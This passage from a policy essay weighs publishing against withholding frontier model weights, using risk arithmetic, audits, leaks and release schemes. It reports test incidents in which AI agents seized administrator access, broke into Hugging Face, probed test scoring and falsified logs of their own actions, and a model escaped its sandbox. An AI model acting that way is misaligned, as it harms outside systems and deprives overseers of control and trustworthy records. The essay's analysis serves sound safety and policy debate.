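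Publishing weights isn't necessarily safer, because a laboratory has to develop the model first either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster while it develops and tests a model. It then publishes the weights, and 1,000 outside groups run the model, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of these groups causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, even though each group is a hundred times less likely to cause one than the laboratory. That risk is in addition to the laboratory's original 1%.

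antirez could reply that the groups' risk would be much lower than that, because developers publish open models after testing them, and after similarly capable models have been available as services for some time. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises from an open model that trails the frontier. It is less reassuring about an open model at the frontier, and testing doesn't always find the problem. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave this badly.

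The accidents are also evidence about open models. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that the models in their tests lacked the safeguards on their public products, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A downloaded model has no such filters, so in this respect the tests resemble an open release. Anthropic thinks this kind of behaviour is unlikely unless somebody tells the model to hack something. Most people who download a model will not do that, but some will, and the summer's accidents are a fair indication of what could happen when a model of that strength goes further than its user intended.

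MacCarthy reports that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. This is a single second-hand case, but it does not support the idea that open models are better behaved than closed ones.

Nobody can say whether closed or open-weight models cause more accidents per use. Anthropic could search its own records, and it still missed a case the first time. Nobody has comparable records of how people use downloaded models, so a lack of reported accidents with them would prove little.

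danielms's argument does not favour publishing frontier weights either. If the danger is that a few companies will build something nobody can contain, the remedy is to stop them, and danielms wants an outside regulator to do so. The post says only that this does not require a ban on open-weight models. That seems right for now, since it depends on open models remaining too weak to do the research. If one became strong enough, a ban on frontier development would have to cover any government or company with the chips to use it.

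### Stolen and leaked weights

A company may be able to end an accident during testing by shutting the model down, but it can no more recall stolen weights than published ones. The best-known leak happened in early 2023, after Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted them on the internet forum 4chan, and Meta could not get the copies back.

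Meta had been handing out copies of its weights. Closed developers don't give their customers copies, so a thief would need an insider or a break-in to get them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos models were good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By Anthropic's own assessment, most teams had met its targets by early summer.

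The incident at OpenAI suggests that a model could also steal weights. On 19 July, agents running in one of OpenAI's tests gained administrator control over a group of its computers and obtained credentials for several internal services. They were trying to pass a test, not to steal weights. But the company's failure to keep its own agents out of its systems raises doubts about whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

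antirez concludes that "the real risk is leaks, not releases". However, a leak is dangerous because it puts the weights in the hands of outsiders, and a release does this on purpose. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of getting a model's weights. Over three years the chance is about 14% (1 − 0.95³), which is serious but much lower than the 100% that comes with publication. If the chance were 90% a year, withholding would achieve little beyond a short delay, so the case for withholding depends heavily on how good the companies' security is.

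A leak can be worse than a release in some ways. A thief may take a model that the company has not finished testing, and the theft may go unnoticed, so defenders get no chance to prepare. But a government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, while a published model also reaches criminals.

### Publication or outside audit

Publishing the weights would help with some failures at closed laboratories and make others worse:

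| Failure | What publishing the weights would do | What an outside audit could do |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks out during a test before release | Nothing, because publication comes later | Check that the test environment is sealed |
| A company misses a breach or keeps quiet about it | Very little, because the evidence is in the company's records | Search the records and make sure the victims know |
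| A released model is reckless in a way that its developer missed | Let anyone look for the problem, but leave the flawed copies in use | Look for the problem, if the company gives auditors deep access |
| Someone steals the weights | Make theft pointless by giving the thief the weights | Test the company's security |
| People run powerful agents without safeguards | Let many more people do it | Almost nothing once people have downloaded the weights |

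Publication has a clear advantage only in the third case, where outsiders might notice something that the company and its chosen auditors missed. Audits work better in most of the other cases, provided the auditors have enough access.

METR's investigation at OpenAI is an encouraging example. OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scoring worked. METR also found that they had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records it evaluated. This matters for any company that relies on such records to find its accidents. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from the models' weights.

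Two investigators from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation. OpenAI chose the range of dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another, so METR could not judge why the company had missed the earlier warnings. METR says it stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

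The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover more, including whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Anthropic has promised METR wider access when it investigates incidents at Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. Redaction could still be a problem. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, says Anthropic's "aggressive redactions" were a large part of why some readers found the study unconvincing. The essayist works for a competitor, but the complaint is natural when a company can redact its auditor's report.

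Another possibility is to shorten the time a company has a model to itself. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have access to the model for at least 90 days before that use. A company could comply by offering the model as a service, without publishing its weights. This would give outsiders time to find flaws before the model helped build its successor, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because that accident happened during a test, with a model that was never meant for release.

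A legal duty to report accidents would address the delays more directly, if legislators wrote it well. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report certain serious events, but only those outside structured testing. Every break-in described above happened during a test, so the bill would not have required the companies to report any of them.

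A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report incidents and the risks of using models internally. *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, calls it a real attempt but warns that it would leave enforcement to a single official and permanently bar the states from stepping in if that official did nothing. antirez would go further than either bill. He thinks no company should decide alone that its model is safe enough, and he wants an international safety organisation, recognised by the frontier companies' home governments, to share in that judgment. Such a body could inspect a laboratory before an accident, whether or not the company later released the weights.

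## What can be learned by delaying and testing a release

Any serious test of a model takes time, and people who could have used the model go without it in the meantime. The delay is worth that loss only if the developer might learn something that changes its decision about the release.

Economists worked out how to value such a delay in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. Someone who preserves the land can still develop it later, but developing it is irreversible. If people will know more in a few years about what the land is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, usually called option value, because it lets them use that knowledge. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached much the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

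*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about how companies should adopt AI, gives the general rule that a firm facing an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should usually want more than a positive expected return before it commits. A developer with a new model seems to be in a similar position, since it can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published.

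### A two-period example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will be useful for two six-month periods. Publishing its weights brings a benefit of 10 in each period. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it at any time causes a loss of 300. A perfect test would take one period.

| | Model is safe (95%) | Model is dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
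| Release now | 20 | −280 | 5 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Wait without testing, then release | 10 | −290 | −5 |

Releasing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average, while waiting for the test is worth 9.5, nearly twice as much. Waiting gives up a benefit of 10 but prevents an average loss of 14.5 (5% of 290). A developer that compared releasing now only with never releasing would miss this option and publish.

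Delaying a release helps as a precaution only if someone uses the time to find something out. A developer that waits without testing and then publishes anyway does worse than one that publishes at once.

Real tests miss some dangerous models. If a test catches a fraction d of dangerous models and never blocks a safe one, waiting is worth −5 + 14.5d. This beats immediate release, which is worth 5, only if d is greater than about 0.69 (10 ÷ 14.5). If the test catches half of all dangerous models, waiting is worth only 2.25.

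False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. Waiting is worth 8.05 with a test that catches 90% of dangerous models, but if the test also blocks a third of the safe ones, that value falls to about 4.9, and the developer would do slightly better to publish immediately.

Whether to wait also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how large the loss would be. If the chance of danger were 1%, releasing now would be worth 17 and waiting for a perfect test only 9.9, so waiting would be a mistake. If the chance were still 5% but the loss were 3,000, releasing now would be worth −130, and the developer should publish only after a test that catches at least 94% of dangerous models. People who agree about everything else in the example can therefore disagree about whether to wait because they disagree about the danger.

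Waiting is less valuable if another developer might publish anyway. Suppose there is a chance q that a rival will immediately publish an equally useful and equally dangerous model, whatever the first developer does. If the rival publishes, the public gets the same benefits and faces the same danger either way, so waiting achieves nothing. The advantage of waiting is therefore multiplied by 1 − q. With a perfect test, it falls from 4.5 to 0.9 if q is 80%.

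In this example, a high q never makes waiting worse than releasing. But some costs of waiting remain even if the rival releases, such as the price of the test and lost customers. If these costs total 1, waiting for a perfect test is worthwhile only if q is below about 78%.

### Whether withholding can be undone

The example assumes that the developer can always publish later. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published its largest version 264 days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Withholding one model for a limited time is one of the most reversible decisions of this kind.

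A general policy of withholding is harder to undo. Companies that hold the weights gain money and influence each year, and if this led to lasting domination, nobody could reverse that either. If waiting one period added a 1.5% chance of a permanent loss of 300 through concentrated control, the expected loss of 4.5 (0.015 × 300) would cancel the entire advantage of waiting for a perfect test. A six-month delay of one model is very unlikely to add that much risk, but a permanent ban on all open frontier models might. Option value is therefore a much better argument for short delays than for lasting bans.

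The developer also has to be willing to publish if the test goes well. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* warns that a chance to decide later is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful decision to make at the end. A company that sells access to a closed model may go on finding reasons to wait because, as Commey points out, it keeps its subscription revenue whether or not the delay makes anyone safer.

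A company may also have the opposite bias and publish too early to win users or undercut a competitor, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse. A fixed decision date helps prevent endless delay, but it does not give the company a reason to give weight to other people's losses.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of GPT-OSS

The best-documented test of this kind is OpenAI's test of GPT-OSS before its release on 5 August 2025. Developers of open models had usually checked whether the release version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would alter the model first, so the OpenAI team altered it before testing.

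OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a model like GPT-OSS from scratch. They trained GPT-OSS to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to search the web more effectively. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

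The results were fairly reassuring. The altered model scored lower than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's biology tests, where it was a single point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered model was good at written questions, but even after extra training it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

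Training the model to hack barely helped. In OpenAI's simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it had hints. Many of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising ideas, and had little to do with security.

The altered GPT-OSS generally scored highest among open models on the biology tests, but often only by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing GPT-OSS might slightly increase what people could do with open models. They had not retrained the competing models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overestimated what GPT-OSS would add.

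None of this gives a value for d. OpenAI ran the test on one model and did not find serious danger, either because the model was safe or because the test missed something. Estimating d would require running the same procedure on models already known to be dangerous and counting how many it caught. Catching nine out of nine would be good evidence that d is above 0.69, since a test with a d of exactly 0.69 would catch all nine only about 3.5% of the time (0.69⁹). There probably aren't nine suitable models, but OpenAI could at least have run the test on ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it was already treating as High in biology.

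The OpenAI team listed several reasons why the test might have missed something. Their training sets were small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not try restoring the biology documents they had filtered out of its original training. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. An attacker could also make repeated attempts. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level security puzzle to solve about 75% of them. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably expose the group.

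The test is more convincing because few attackers have OpenAI's training methods. It was also quick, since OpenAI had announced only in July that it was delaying the model for further safety testing. A delay of a few weeks uses up little of a model's useful life, so even a test that catches a modest share of dangerous models could justify it. The example's threshold of 0.69 is high because its test takes half of the model's useful life.

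### How much time withholding buys

The time available for testing depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate was three months. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture.

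The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Commey, the institute's tests in 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The institute considers the evidence from its longer exercises weaker, because they covered only a few simulated networks.

A developer of closed models therefore gains roughly four to seven months by keeping its weights private. That is long enough for a test like OpenAI's, but not for a trial like the one with novices, whose results appeared about half a year after the laboratory work.

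A developer of open models may gain much less by delaying a release. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5 on 11 February. They scored about 148 and 147 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and the uncertainty in either score is larger than the difference. If Moonshot had held its model back for six months of testing, anyone who wanted something similar would have had to wait only two weeks for GLM-5, so q is close to 1 for a single developer in that position.

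Moonshot moved even faster with its next big release, Kimi K3, offering it as a service on 16 July and publishing the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. The Wire China reports that within a day of its launch, K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for coding the visible parts of websites. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so within seven weeks people could download a model that ranked above it on that skill. By Moonshot's own account, K3 still trailed the top closed models overall.

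Keeping weights private may not prevent other companies from copying a model's abilities. According to the Manhattan Institute, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. But the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3. If the accusation is true, a closed developer shortens its own lead by selling access to its model.

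Most individuals and small organisations can download the largest open models but lack the hardware to run them. Moonshot, for example, recommends running K3 on at least 64 specialised AI chips, which most of them would have to rent. Smaller versions and cheaper computing may reduce this obstacle.

Export controls could lengthen the lag, and Amodei wants to use them to keep advanced chips out of China. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because a company needs a great many of them to train a frontier model. But as Commey notes, restricting chips cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. The American government also loosened its rules in January 2026, when it began considering exports of H200-class chips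 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

The Chinese government could change q more than any American rule could. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, though he warned about AI in the same speech. The Wire China suggests that China may now need limits on open models. Withholding American weights mostly delays American models as long as Beijing encourages publication, but it would gain an American developer much more time if Beijing imposed such limits.

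### Whom a delay holds back

A delay affects some groups more than others. An intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a withheld model, distill it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign alternative, but a small hospital's security staff usually cannot. Commey shows with a mathematical model that if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding gives those attackers a temporary advantage.

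In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders need about 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, roughly 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one (e^−0.95 and e^−0.70). If the model were equally useful to both groups, publishing it would therefore add more to the defenders' abilities.

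But this leaves out amateurs, who have few other ways to get such a model, so publishing it would give them almost all of its power. There may be many of them, and using a model can be very cheap. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated hacking exercise would cost about $85 with Claude Opus at advertised prices, but only $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Withholding weights may prevent a lot of ordinary crime even if it does little to stop a foreign government.

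A developer could also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This head start is useful only if the defenders are protected before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. In Commey's main example, defenders take almost five months on average to protect themselves, and a four-month head start would succeed about half the time. If defenders took two years on average and attackers needed three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start would succeed 11% of the time.

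All of these rates are invented, and the best policy changes with them. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control came out best in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the range and in 32.3% when he widened it. The model is most useful for showing what to measure, and Commey says nobody has yet measured how long real attackers and defenders take to find substitutes.

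### Waiting for the first small disaster

Some people would rather publish weights now and react to what goes wrong. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of risky technologies, distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which is risky because nobody can undo the technology. In August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended a form of learning by doing for open weights.

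His reasons are mainly political. He thinks people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demand strong measures as soon as a minor one has happened. Campaigning for early action is therefore slow and unpopular, and he would do it only where acting after the first small disaster would be too late. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI as such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

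Alexander thinks that misuse of open weights fails the test. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism worries him more, though he notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An early AI-assisted attack might then kill two people instead of one, and he expects governments would panic and ban open models.

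Alexander's strongest counterargument to his own view is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there may be no attempted attack to serve as a warning before AI makes such attacks far more effective. Suppose that there is one attempt every five years on average, and that AI takes two years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt in those two years is about 67% (e^−0.4). Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent too. If it tripled their frequency, the chance of no warning would fall to about 30% (e^−1.2), which is still uncomfortably high for a disaster of that size.

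Alexander also expects hacking alone to get people's attention. The response to the Hugging Face attack only partly supports this. It consisted mostly of short pauses, proposed bills and voluntary measures, and the White House reportedly exempted open models from its tests. But OpenAI's agents ran on closed models and nobody died. A deadly attack with an open model might well produce the reaction he predicts.

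A bigger problem is that a ban after the first small disaster would not remove the models people had already downloaded. Someone might spend a year planning an attack, and investigators might need months more to discover that AI had helped, especially if the attacker ran an open model privately, so that no company had logs. Developers could publish several stronger models in that time. The warning therefore has to come before anyone publishes a model capable of the large disaster, which may be long before the disaster itself. Alexander's argument is much more convincing for hacking, where small incidents are common, than for biology.

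Alexander is mostly advising AI safety advocates on how to use their limited political influence. He doubts that open weights can last, and he would still support otherwise good policies that happened to make publishing weights harder. Someone could agree with him about what to campaign for and still think a developer should test its own model before publishing it.

### Making release depend on tests

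Özcan and colleagues would match a model's openness to how safe its developer can show it to be. Most current models could probably stay open. If a frontier model was above a danger threshold but valuable to science, its developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. It could also let them study the model in a controlled environment without taking a copy. National AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

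Vetted downloads are the riskiest part of this plan because the weights can leak, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA model. Access through a controlled environment is less convenient, but the developer can revoke it later.

The Manhattan Institute has the opposite complaint, that American companies publish open models too rarely and unpredictably for anyone to plan around them. It proposes giving companies antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, independently evaluated releases. The models would need to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away too much of the company's best work. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models may qualify, but argues that without them developers will keep choosing Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5%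 for American ones.

A schedule makes a temporary delay less likely to become permanent. But a company that would lose its legal protection by missing a release would have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The evaluations would be more trustworthy if the company neither chose nor paid the evaluators.

The approaches differ in what the developer waits for and in what follows an unclear result:

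| Approach | What the developer waits for | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | Credible evidence that it can control the risks | The model stays in a more restricted tier |
| Scheduled release (Manhattan Institute) | A pass from independent evaluators | The release presumably waits, but the schedule adds pressure to publish |
| Head start for defenders (Commey) | Defenders to reach milestones such as tested fixes | The head start may need to be longer, unless attackers already have a substitute |
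| Reacting to a small disaster (Alexander) | Nothing | The developer publishes, and the government may restrict later models |

### Who decides when a test is inconclusive

OpenAI itself made the decision about GPT-OSS. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing method as an outside party, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

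METR considered six of its recommendations urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out all but one, which was to give clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders could therefore see the model's scores but could not tell what score would have led OpenAI to withhold the weights.

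In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. METR provided some outside scrutiny, but it could only advise. The paper also points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

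After an inconclusive test, the decision to publish still depends on how large a loss a dangerous model would cause. In the two-period example, a developer with one period left should publish if the remaining chance of danger is below about 3.3% (10 ÷ 300). If a model passes a test that catches half of all dangerous models, the chance falls from 5% to about 2.6%, so the developer should publish. Someone who expects a loss of 1,000 instead of 300 would publish only if the chance were below 1%, so would withhold the same model. The decision therefore depends on whose estimate of the loss is used, and a company that profits from either publishing or withholding is a poor choice to make that estimate.

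Brooks would leave the decision to the developer, and Amodei does not say who should make it. A public body with no stake in the model would be less biased, but it could still set its standard to suit the result. It could avoid this by publishing its thresholds before the test and saying what would follow an unclear result. It might then allow one more round of testing, after which the developer could release the weights unless the body gave specific reasons against it. A more cautious body could require the developer to produce new evidence of safety before releasing the weights. People would still disagree about which default was right, but they would do so before anyone knew which model it would affect.

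Commey also recommends that the decision maker write down what would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model, a sharp fall in the cost of running models, or evidence that people are removing the safeguards. Such a list is more useful after a decision to withhold, because a developer that has kept its weights can still publish them if a rival publishes an equally capable model, while a developer whose published weights are being misused can only be more careful with its next model.
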